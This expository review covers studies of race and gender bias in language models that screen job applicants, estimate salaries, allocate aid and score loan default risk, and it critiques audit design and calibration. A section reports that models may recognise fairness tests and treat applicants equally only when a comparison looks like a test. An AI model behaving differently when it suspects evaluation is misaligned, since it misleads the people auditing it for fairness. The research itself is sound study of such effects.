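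The original result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the American population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded to how familiar a name was rather than to race. An applicant with a rare name loses the place either way, but an engineer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

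Chat models, which read an application and give it a rating, produced different results in the same year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* used applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in Texas. The researchers made eight versions of each application, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white ones.

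The school district serves a diverse population, which might have influenced the ratings. The researchers therefore reran the test on GPT-3.5 with the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and found similar differences. An instruction to follow anti-discrimination rules did not remove the differences either. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest that post-training intended to correct bias causes the differences, but they did not test this.

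*JobFair* (2024) had ten models score male, female and neutral versions of the same résumés, and found significant gender gaps in seven of them.

The largest audit by number of résumés found that the effect of race depended on sex. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. The researchers drew each résumé's work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, then used a regression to compare applicants with similar qualifications. The table shows how each group's score and chance of scoring at least 80 differed from those of white men. About 35% of all applicants scored at least 80.

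| Group | Difference in score (points) | Difference in chance of scoring 80 or more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 |

Differences of less than half a point can have these effects because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average penalty of 0.30 points could mean that about 6% of Black men scored five points lower, which would put some of them below the cut-off.

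In 2025 the researchers extended the test to four more models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

The summary also estimates that these effects could change the prospects of 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. Those numbers are probably too high. Dividing 820,000 by the 1.4-point effect gives about 59 million people, so the estimate seems to be based on nearly every white woman in the labour force applying for a job screened this way.

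### Fourteen models compared

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to 14 models from different years. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Seven models clearly favoured Black names, and four had gaps that could be due to chance. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, slightly favoured Black names, but their results were not significant once the researchers corrected for testing 14 models.

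The table shows a selection of the gaps. Positive numbers favour white or male applicants, and negative numbers favour Black or female ones. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after that allowance.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
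| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

Most of the later models therefore favour Black applicants, women or both, usually by less than 2 points. The pattern appears in models from eight companies, so one developer's methods are unlikely to explain it. It is also consistent with an earlier study by Castleman and colleagues, in which models had to choose between equally qualified résumés and selected white men at the lowest rate overall.

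The evidence for a change between generations is weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model tested from before 2024. Other audits of GPT-3.5 have had mixed results. An and colleagues found that it favoured women, and the study of Texas teachers found that it favoured both women and minority applicants. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two further audits of the same version of GPT-3.5: one found extensive race and gender bias, and the other found none. Differences in prompts, names and output format may explain some of this variation, and they make GPT-3.5-turbo a poor baseline for a whole generation.

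Gao and colleagues also suggest that models have become more neutral as alignment training has matured. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, since GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) shows no clear gap on race or sex. But Qwen3.5 (February 2026) and GLM-5.1 (April 2026) favour Black names by more than GPT-4o-mini did in 2024.

GPT-oss-120b's results warrant caution because the model returned a yes for 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same jobs, prompt and method of creating applicants. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Most other models had similar rates in both tests.

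The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than that among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, a figure they attribute to Kline and colleagues after adjustment for employer and occupation. But the model's gap is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result. The human gap was much larger in proportion to the number of callbacks, at 9% of the Black applicants' contact rate compared with about 2% for the model.

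### Salary estimates

Models can treat applicants differently in salary estimates as well as in interview decisions, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* asked models for both. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

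Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate in both roles. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

The male and female versions differed in more than the name. Each began with an "identity header" containing a name, a title such as Mr. or Mrs., and pronouns, and each included descriptive words that people tend to associate with one sex. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", while a woman with the same work history might be "empathetic" and a "people manager". A recruiter could reasonably see some of those words as relevant to pay.

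To separate the effects, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and made every combination of header and wording. Call the average salary estimates for the four combinations:

- FF: female header, female-coded wording
- FM: female header, male-coded wording
- MF: male header, female-coded wording
- MM: male header, male-coded wording

The effect of the header is the average change when only the header switches from female to male. The effect of the wording is the average change when only the wording does:

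header effect = ½ × [(MF − FF) + (MM − FM)]

wording effect = ½ × [(FM − FF) + (MM − MF)]

These parts add up to MM − FF, the full difference between the original male and female versions, so the researchers could calculate how much each part contributed. They left out GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired by then. The table shows the results in the recruiter role as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions.

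| Model | Header effect | Wording effect | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The header accounted for 59% of the full difference for DeepSeek, 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral, the three models with a clear header effect. In the senior expert role, only Llama had a clear header effect (1.99%). The wording raised the estimate for every model in both roles. The main result of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore overstates the effect of a name, although real applicants may also describe themselves in ways that differ by sex.

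A group can have an advantage at one stage of hiring and a disadvantage at another. DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but the DeepSeek model in the salary study estimated lower pay when the name was female. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. A model asked for a salary may also be predicting what the person would be paid, so its answer could reflect existing pay gaps rather than a judgement of ability.

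### Combinations of race and sex

Testing race and sex separately can miss a group that scores poorly. In the data from An and colleagues, Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, a difference of borderline significance. That average combines a bonus for Black women with a penalty for Black men.

Black men also did worst in Wilson and Caliskan's main test of embedding models. White men had a significant advantage over them in all 27 combinations of model and occupation, and Black women did in 66.7%. White men and white women differed much less. Men had the advantage in 18.5% of combinations and women in 25.9%. However, these comparisons used the names chosen to match population shares, so the familiarity of white names may explain part of the gap between white and Black men.

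Webster compared six combinations of race and sex in free chat tools and found effects that varied with the tool, the résumé and the group. Some looked very large when measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, and some of Webster's results were above 2. But when a tool gives nearly the same score every time, the spread is so small that even a small difference produces a high *d*. If scores typically vary by half a point, a one-point difference gives a *d* of 2. The difference in points is a better guide to whether a candidate would lose an interview.

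### Age, disability, dialect and other signs

Human employers also discriminate by age. Kline and colleagues found that graduation dates implying an age over 40 lowered the chance of contact by 0.6 percentage points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a review of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. The main audits of models can't show whether models do the same, because Gao and colleagues and the salary study kept age constant across the versions they compared.

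For disability, Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés. Résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award ranked first in only 25% of cases, although an award should help an applicant.

The way a person writes can affect what a model suggests for them, even without a name. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, also cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people whose text was in African American English. A cover letter or an interview transcript could reveal a dialect even after software has removed the name.

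The audit of GPT-3.5 that reported no race or gender bias did find discrimination based on pregnancy status and political affiliation. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased on race and gender than earlier ones but still showed substantial bias based on applicants' educational background.

### Direction and size by generation

The table lists the main results for race and sex alongside those for human employers. The results use different units, so their sizes can be compared only where both are percentage-point differences in callback rates.

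| Study | Who or what judged | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Employers, published 2004 | White names +3.20 points | No significant gap in sales jobs |
| Kline and colleagues | Employers, published 2022 | White names +2.1 points | No average gap |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models, 2023–24 | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests, or 22.2% with equally common names | Male names ahead in 51.9% of tests |
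| *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* | Eight chat models, up to early 2024 | Minority applicants generally rated moderately higher | Women rated moderately higher |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Black men −0.30 and Black women +0.38 on a 100-point scale, relative to white men | Women +0.45 on the same scale |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | White names +2.12 points | Men +1.92 points |
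| Gao and colleagues | 13 models for race and 12 for sex, 2024–26 | From no clear gap to Black names +3.01 points | From no clear gap to women +5.80 points |
| *Before a Human Reads the Name* | Five older models estimating salaries | Varies by model | Male versions +0.98% to +2.82%, partly because of wording |

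## Why audits of the same kind of decision disagree

Name-based audits of hiring have found advantages for white names, for Black names and for neither, sometimes in the same model. The studies differ in their models, résumés, names and questions, so comparing their published results can't show which difference matters. Even within a single 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, models preferred female names when choosing among several job candidates but offered lower salaries to candidates with female names when setting pay for one candidate at a time. More recent experiments change one part of an audit and keep the rest the same.

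### A reversal between rating and ranking

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used requests for charitable aid instead of job applications. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, then made 600 versions by adding names that signalled four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

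In the rating task, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the ranking task, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, a small penalty equal to losing one place in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places below, which could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. Only Asian claimants clearly went from scoring higher than white claimants to ranking lower.

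If question format had this effect everywhere, it could explain much of the disagreement among hiring audits, but not all of it, because audits that showed models one applicant at a time have also found effects in both directions.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). For each field, they used 12 invented files from the public set that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues released with *AgentFairBench* (2026). They presented each file under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They sent a total of 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated files from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked files in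 groups of four, with ties allowed.

Some groups of four were transparent, meaning that they contained the same file under four names, one for each racial or ethnic group. Others were disguised, with four files of different quality and the names rotated among them. A simple rotation looks like this:

| | Strongest file | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | White name | Black name | Hispanic name | Asian name |
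| List 2 | Black name | White name | Asian name | Hispanic name |
| List 3 | Hispanic name | Asian name | White name | Black name |
| List 4 | Asian name | Hispanic name | Black name | White name |

Each file appears once with each group across the four lists, so differences in quality between the files cancel out, yet no single list looks like a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran also balanced the order in which the files appeared.

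They planned 36 comparisons, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their main test was whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this test alone could not rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

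Black job applicants received slightly higher ratings than white ones, by 0.047 points (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), or one extra point for every 21 Black applicants. That is about half the advantage in Lukk's study. The advantage may well be real, since four of the five models favored Black applicants and the gap in lending was almost identical. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

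### How small a disparity the test could find

An audit may find no disparity because none exists or because the audit is too small or noisy to detect it. Planting a disparity of known size in the data tests whether the analysis can recover it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 standard deviations and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, they recovered 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty would be roughly 0.06 on this scale, so the test shows that the analysis can detect effects much larger than the one in dispute.

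An equivalence test is more informative here. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect worth ruling out, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margin, the data are evidence against an effect that large in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings as their margins.

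Their first 150 disguised hiring lists were too few to settle the matter, so they added 600 more. Across all 750, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027:

0.008 ± (1.645 × 0.027) = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the interval are within 0.067 of zero, so any ranking penalty in hiring is probably no larger than 0.052 positions. The same method gives an upper limit of 0.084 points for the rating advantage in hiring, just inside the margin.

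The ranking result has three limitations. Vohra and Ravikiran decided to add lists after seeing the first estimate, which they disclose. The result concerns Black applicants, whereas the 0.067 penalty in Lukk's study was for Asian claimants. The models could also give ties, so they might still penalise a group when they have to rank everyone in strict order.

The rankings in lending and triage are less certain because the researchers added no lists there. The table shows the smallest gap each test had an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 times the standard error.

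| Field | Rating gap between Black and white applicants | Smallest detectable ranking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 points | 0.074 positions |
| Lending | +0.045 points | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | +0.003 points | 0.232 positions |

The audit could therefore have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or triage. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lists, so detecting a penalty that small would take about 580 lists in lending and 1,800 in triage, and the audit used 150 for each.

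Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's aid appeals on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the aid appeals may cause the reversal, or Lukk's ranking result may be partly due to chance.

The order of the files mattered about as much as race. The first file in a disguised list gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance. Still, in an audit that listed white names first more often than Black ones, a position effect could look like racial bias.

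### When a model can recognise the test

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, once as an open question and once with a list of possible answers that included a fairness test. They also used two kinds of control list in which all four names came from the same group.

| What differed between the four files | Tied | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
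|---|---|---|---|
| Race signalled by the name (transparent) | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality (disguised) | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality only | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The open question is the better measure because the multiple-choice answers probably suggested the idea of a fairness test. With multiple choice, the models labeled 74% of the lists that differed only in quality as fairness tests.

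A tie between identical files shows nothing about a model's racial preference, because a tie is the correct answer and the instructions allowed it. A model that ranks white applicants higher in close contests between different people could still tie four copies of one résumé.

Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided money. The typical model split the $10,000 equally every time when comparisons were transparent, but for only 2% of the lists that varied race when they were disguised. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 in transparent comparisons to $121 in disguised ones. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences could not cancel out.

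Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised a test, or may have learned from similar tests in their training data, but accepts that equal treatment may simply be correct. To support the first two explanations, Lukk notes that the models split the money equally only 3% of the time when the appeals differed in the cause of the person's need. But the cause can be a reason to treat people differently, and the models gave $469 more, on average, to people whose need came from outside events than to people whose own choices had caused it. A hobby gives no such reason, so it is a better comparison, and the models always tied the files that differed by hobby. The models also usually described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of reading otherwise identical files.

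Test-like wording also changed answers in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), which asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with attributes such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. However, asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" also changes the question, so the different answers don't prove that the models recognised a test.

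### Different tasks and different signs of identity

Changing the task can matter more than rewording the question. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 statements containing stereotypes. Across three wordings of the same question, the answer changed for 10.5% of statements. Asking an identical question three times changed the answer for 6.3%, so rewording added only about 4 percentage points to ordinary noise. But when the same statements were put into four kinds of task, the less biased model in one task was the more biased one in another for 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models. *BiAxisBias* did not test applications. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings of the rating instructions and found no detectable effect on the racial gap.

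A model can also pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models that are now old. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information on 98% of ambiguous questions designed to expose stereotypes. But when asked to write profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job, it tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

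That task requires the model to treat the two people differently, which ordinary screening does not. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. The indirect test can reveal an association that direct questions miss, but it doesn't measure how often that association would change a hiring decision.

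Audits can also disagree because they signal identity in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied models giving users advice on health, salaries and law. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements, and sex through all of these except dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two race cues gave clearly opposite results, and the same was true for sex. A researcher who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex.

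Names were often weak signals of a person's group. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. An audit that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model did not associate the names with a group. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test whether their models associated the names with the intended groups. They used surnames as well as first names, which may have made the groups easier to identify.

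Audits differ on whether implicit or explicit signs of identity produce more bias. Ul Haq and colleagues found small biases in JEV, a model built to make decisions, particularly when names or other implicit signs conveyed identity. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person's text was in dialect.

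### Unequal files, few files and many comparisons

An audit can also create a disparity by giving one group weaker applications, as happened in Vohra and Ravikiran's first test of rewording. Under one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, a gap about nine times the size of the main rating result and in the opposite direction. The cause was the schedule for assigning names. Suppose a program repeatedly goes through 12 résumés in a fixed order while cycling through four groups of names. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first résumé always gets a white name and the second always gets a Black one. The real schedule had a similar flaw, and the résumés that received Black names had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers gave every résumé an equal share of names from each group, the gap disappeared.

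Using few files makes an audit less reliable, even when the groups are balanced. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is close to the cutoff, and a set of 12 files may contain hardly any such applicants. This may be one reason Vohra and Ravikiran found a small callback gap, while Gao and colleagues, who used thousands of job advertisements, found gaps of a point or more in several models.

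Morla and colleagues' results changed when they doubled their hiring set from 12 files to 24. Across hiring, lending and triage, four of their 34 tests were significant after correction, all in hiring. None of those four had been significant after correction with the first 12 files alone. Another result was significant in the first 12 files but did not appear in the next 12. In the four significant results, white men had the lowest average scores, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. This is broadly consistent with the small rating advantage for Black applicants in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, though both studies used the same original 12 files.

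Comparing several groups also requires the right measure of noise. Morla and colleagues scored each file under names from six groups and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In an earlier draft, they compared this with the difference between two runs of the same file, got a ratio of about 2.4, and concluded that there was substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six scores will usually be further apart than two scores, even if names have no effect. For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected differences are:

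- two scores: 1.128σ
- six scores: 2.534σ

The ratio is 2.25, so chance could account for almost all of the apparent disparity. The same error affects flip rates. If a model says yes at random 10% of the time, two runs differ 18% of the time, but six versions of a file do not all get the same answer 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶). The correct baseline for six versions is six runs of an unchanged file.

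Testing many differences also creates false alarms. If names had no effect, 36 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce 1.8 false alarms on average, with an 84% chance of at least one. Vohra and Ravikiran's correction compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if names had no effect) with 0.05 ÷ 36, or 0.0014, and the others with progressively looser limits. The lending rating gap, with a p-value of roughly 0.0025, was not significant after this correction, though it would have looked convincing if it had been the only test in the study.

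### What a credible audit needs

- **The system as the employer runs it.** The audit should use the same model, settings, output format and full prompt, including any company details. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on step-by-step reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Having the models submit decisions through a software function instead of as text made no detectable difference.
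- **Several wordings.** Gan and colleagues compared ways of spending 200 responses per model. Using one prompt for all 200 gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points compared with the full set of prompts, while spreading them at random across many prompts reduced it to 1.9.
- **Several signs of identity.** These should be signs that real applications contain, with many names per group and a separate result for each kind of sign. The auditor should also check whether the model associates each sign with the intended group.
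- **Disguised comparisons with a control.** The files should differ in quality, as real applications do. A matching set with names from only one group shows how large a gap the method produces by chance.
- **Balanced files and positions.** Every group should have the same files and appear equally often in each position. The auditor should check this again for every smaller part of the data.
- **Enough files, including borderline ones.** The auditor should first decide how small a disparity would matter, choose the sample size to match, and plant a disparity of that size to confirm that the analysis can find it.
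- **A plan made in advance.** It should name the main test, the equivalence margin and the correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor should report every comparison and label any later additions.
- **Repeated runs of unchanged files.** These measure ordinary noise, and the number of runs should match the number of groups in the comparison.
- **A test of competence.** Webster gave chat tools résumés that did not fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several tools that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone the same score will pass any test of bias, so the auditor should also check that better-qualified applicants score higher.

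## Scoring borrowers: default risk and loan decisions

A lender needs to know how likely a borrower is to default, because that probability determines whether the loan can be expected to make or lose money. A ranking alone is enough for some other decisions, such as an employer's choice of ten applicants to interview.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a lender gains $1,000 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 from one that ends in default. If p is the probability of default, the average profit on a loan is:

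(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 9,000 = 1,000 − 10,000p

The expected profit is zero when the probability of default, p, is 10%, so lending is profitable only below that risk. In general, the break-even risk is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default.

If borrowers the model scores at 10% default 18% of the time, the lender loses an average of $800 per loan. Errors in the other direction hurt borrowers. If people the model scores at 12% default 6% of the time, the lender turns them away, although it would have earned an average of $400 per loan. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that lenders also use the probability to price loans and to estimate their total losses.

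### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if, among all the people who receive it, the stated share default:

P(default | score = r) = r, for every score r

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts people into bands by score, often ten of them, and compares the actual number of defaults in each band with the number that the scores imply:

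ECE = (1/n) × Σ |defaults in the band − sum of the scores in the band|

Here n is the total number of people, and the sum runs over the bands. Suppose a model scores 600 borrowers at 5%, of whom 30 default, and 400 borrowers at 9%, of whom 72 default. The first band is exactly right. The second has 36 more defaults than predicted, so the error is 36 ÷ 1,000, or 0.036. This small average error turns an expected profit of $340,000 into a loss of $20,000, because all of it falls just below the lender's cut-off. A lender should therefore check calibration near its cut-off as well as on average.

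A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell borrowers apart. For example, a model that gives everyone the average default rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. AUC, used earlier for hiring models, measures only ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged even though a calibrated model's scores would then no longer match actual default rates.

### Calibration and equal error rates

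A model can be calibrated for two groups and still make very different errors about them. Suppose it gives only two scores, 5% and 25%, both accurate for each group. The lender approves everyone scored at 5% and rejects everyone scored at 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at 5% and approved | 800 | 400 |
| Scored at 25% and rejected | 200 | 600 |
| Would default | 90 | 170 |
| Would repay | 910 | 830 |
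| Would repay but rejected | 150 (16% of those who would repay) | 450 (54%) |
| Would default but approved | 40 (44% of those who would default) | 20 (12%) |

A reliable borrower in group B is more than three times as likely to be turned down as one in group A. To equalize the error rates, the lender would have to approve people in group B at a loss of $1,500 each or reject people in group A who would earn it $500 each.

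The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who repay, and y the average score of those who default. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate p, so:

p = (1 − p)x + py, which gives p = x ÷ (1 + x − y)

When two groups of borrowers default at different rates, a calibrated model must give higher average risk scores to one group's repayers, its defaulters, or both. If repayers had the same average score in both groups, and so did defaulters, the two groups would have the same default rate. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives 0% to everyone who repays and 100% to everyone who defaults.

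### How well language models estimate risk

In their census test, Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models from 2024 or earlier whether each of 160,000 Americans earned more than $50,000. For comparison, they fitted two conventional models to data on 1.5 million other people from the same survey: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table shows some of the results for the two ways of asking, a multiple-choice question and a request for a number.

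| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-trained | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

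The language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B was overconfident by 22 percentage points on average, while its base version was underconfident by 7. Asking for a numerical probability instead made most instruction-trained models better calibrated but slightly worse at ranking.

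Some models were also miscalibrated by race. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, the instruction-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people. The gap was much smaller for most of the other models.

A language model can probably predict income more easily than default, because job title is closely related to pay. On another of the survey tasks, predicting whether someone had recently moved house, the language models consistently ranked people less accurately than the logistic regression did.

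Studies of real loans have found the same weakness. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used about 396,000 loans from the American lending platform LendingClub. LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost, reached an AUC of 0.73 after training on most of the loans. Three small language models not trained on the loans reached 0.61 to 0.67. The prompt included the interest rate and risk grade that LendingClub had given each loan, so the models could have done fairly well by repeating LendingClub's assessment.

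Showing a model examples does not close the gap. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026), a language model given a few example borrowers predicted credit card defaults with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest, another method based on decision trees. The language model caught 47% of defaulters, the largest share of any single model, but that share depends on the cut-off, and a lender could catch more defaulters with the random forest by lowering its cut-off. Default is hard for fitted models to predict too. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), XGBoost had an AUC of only 0.64, and GPT with a simple prompt predicted less well.

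In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo suggest interest rates for 1,000 real mortgages from 2022, without mentioning race, and then checked which borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind by late 2024. When the suggested rate was one standard deviation higher, the chance of falling behind was 5.9 percentage points higher, compared with 2.7 points for the lenders' own pricing. But the prompt included each borrower's credit score, which is itself the output of a conventional model. Once the researchers took that score into account, GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions no longer clearly predicted who would fall behind.

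A language model is most likely to outperform standard statistical models when a lender has few past loans to learn from. Cruz and colleagues cite a study by Hegselmann and colleagues in which a language model with further training beat such models on a variety of tasks, but only when there were tens or hundreds of training examples.

### Turning a loan file into text

Loan data usually comes as a table, so the lender has to turn each row into text before a language model can read it. A row might become "age: 32, loan duration: 48 months", "age is 32, loan duration is 48 months", or a full sentence about a 32-year-old who wants a four-year loan. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared several such formats using ten open models and loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States.

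With the plainest format and no examples, every language model did worse than a logistic regression. Many did no better than approving or rejecting everyone. A few combinations of model and format slightly beat the logistic regression. No format was best everywhere, and more natural sentences did not consistently help. Adding two to eight examples improved performance by 5% to 60%, depending on the data and format.

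Azime and colleagues also found that the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women varied with the format, but their figures are too noisy to show which formats are fair. The largest gap for a language model using the plainest format was 0.17. Random guesses, which ignored sex, produced gaps of 0.35 in the American data and 0.38 in the German data. The test sets contained only about 120 to 290 people each, and the comparison used only the creditworthy ones.

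### Newer models and ways to correct a score

Real loan records show only whether a borrower defaulted, not how likely default was. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated companies instead in *ProbabilityBench*. Because they wrote the rules that determine which companies default, they could hide some facts from the models and still calculate the exact risk given the remaining facts. One healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing had a true default risk of 12.3%.

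They measured each model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true probability p and a stated probability q, it is:

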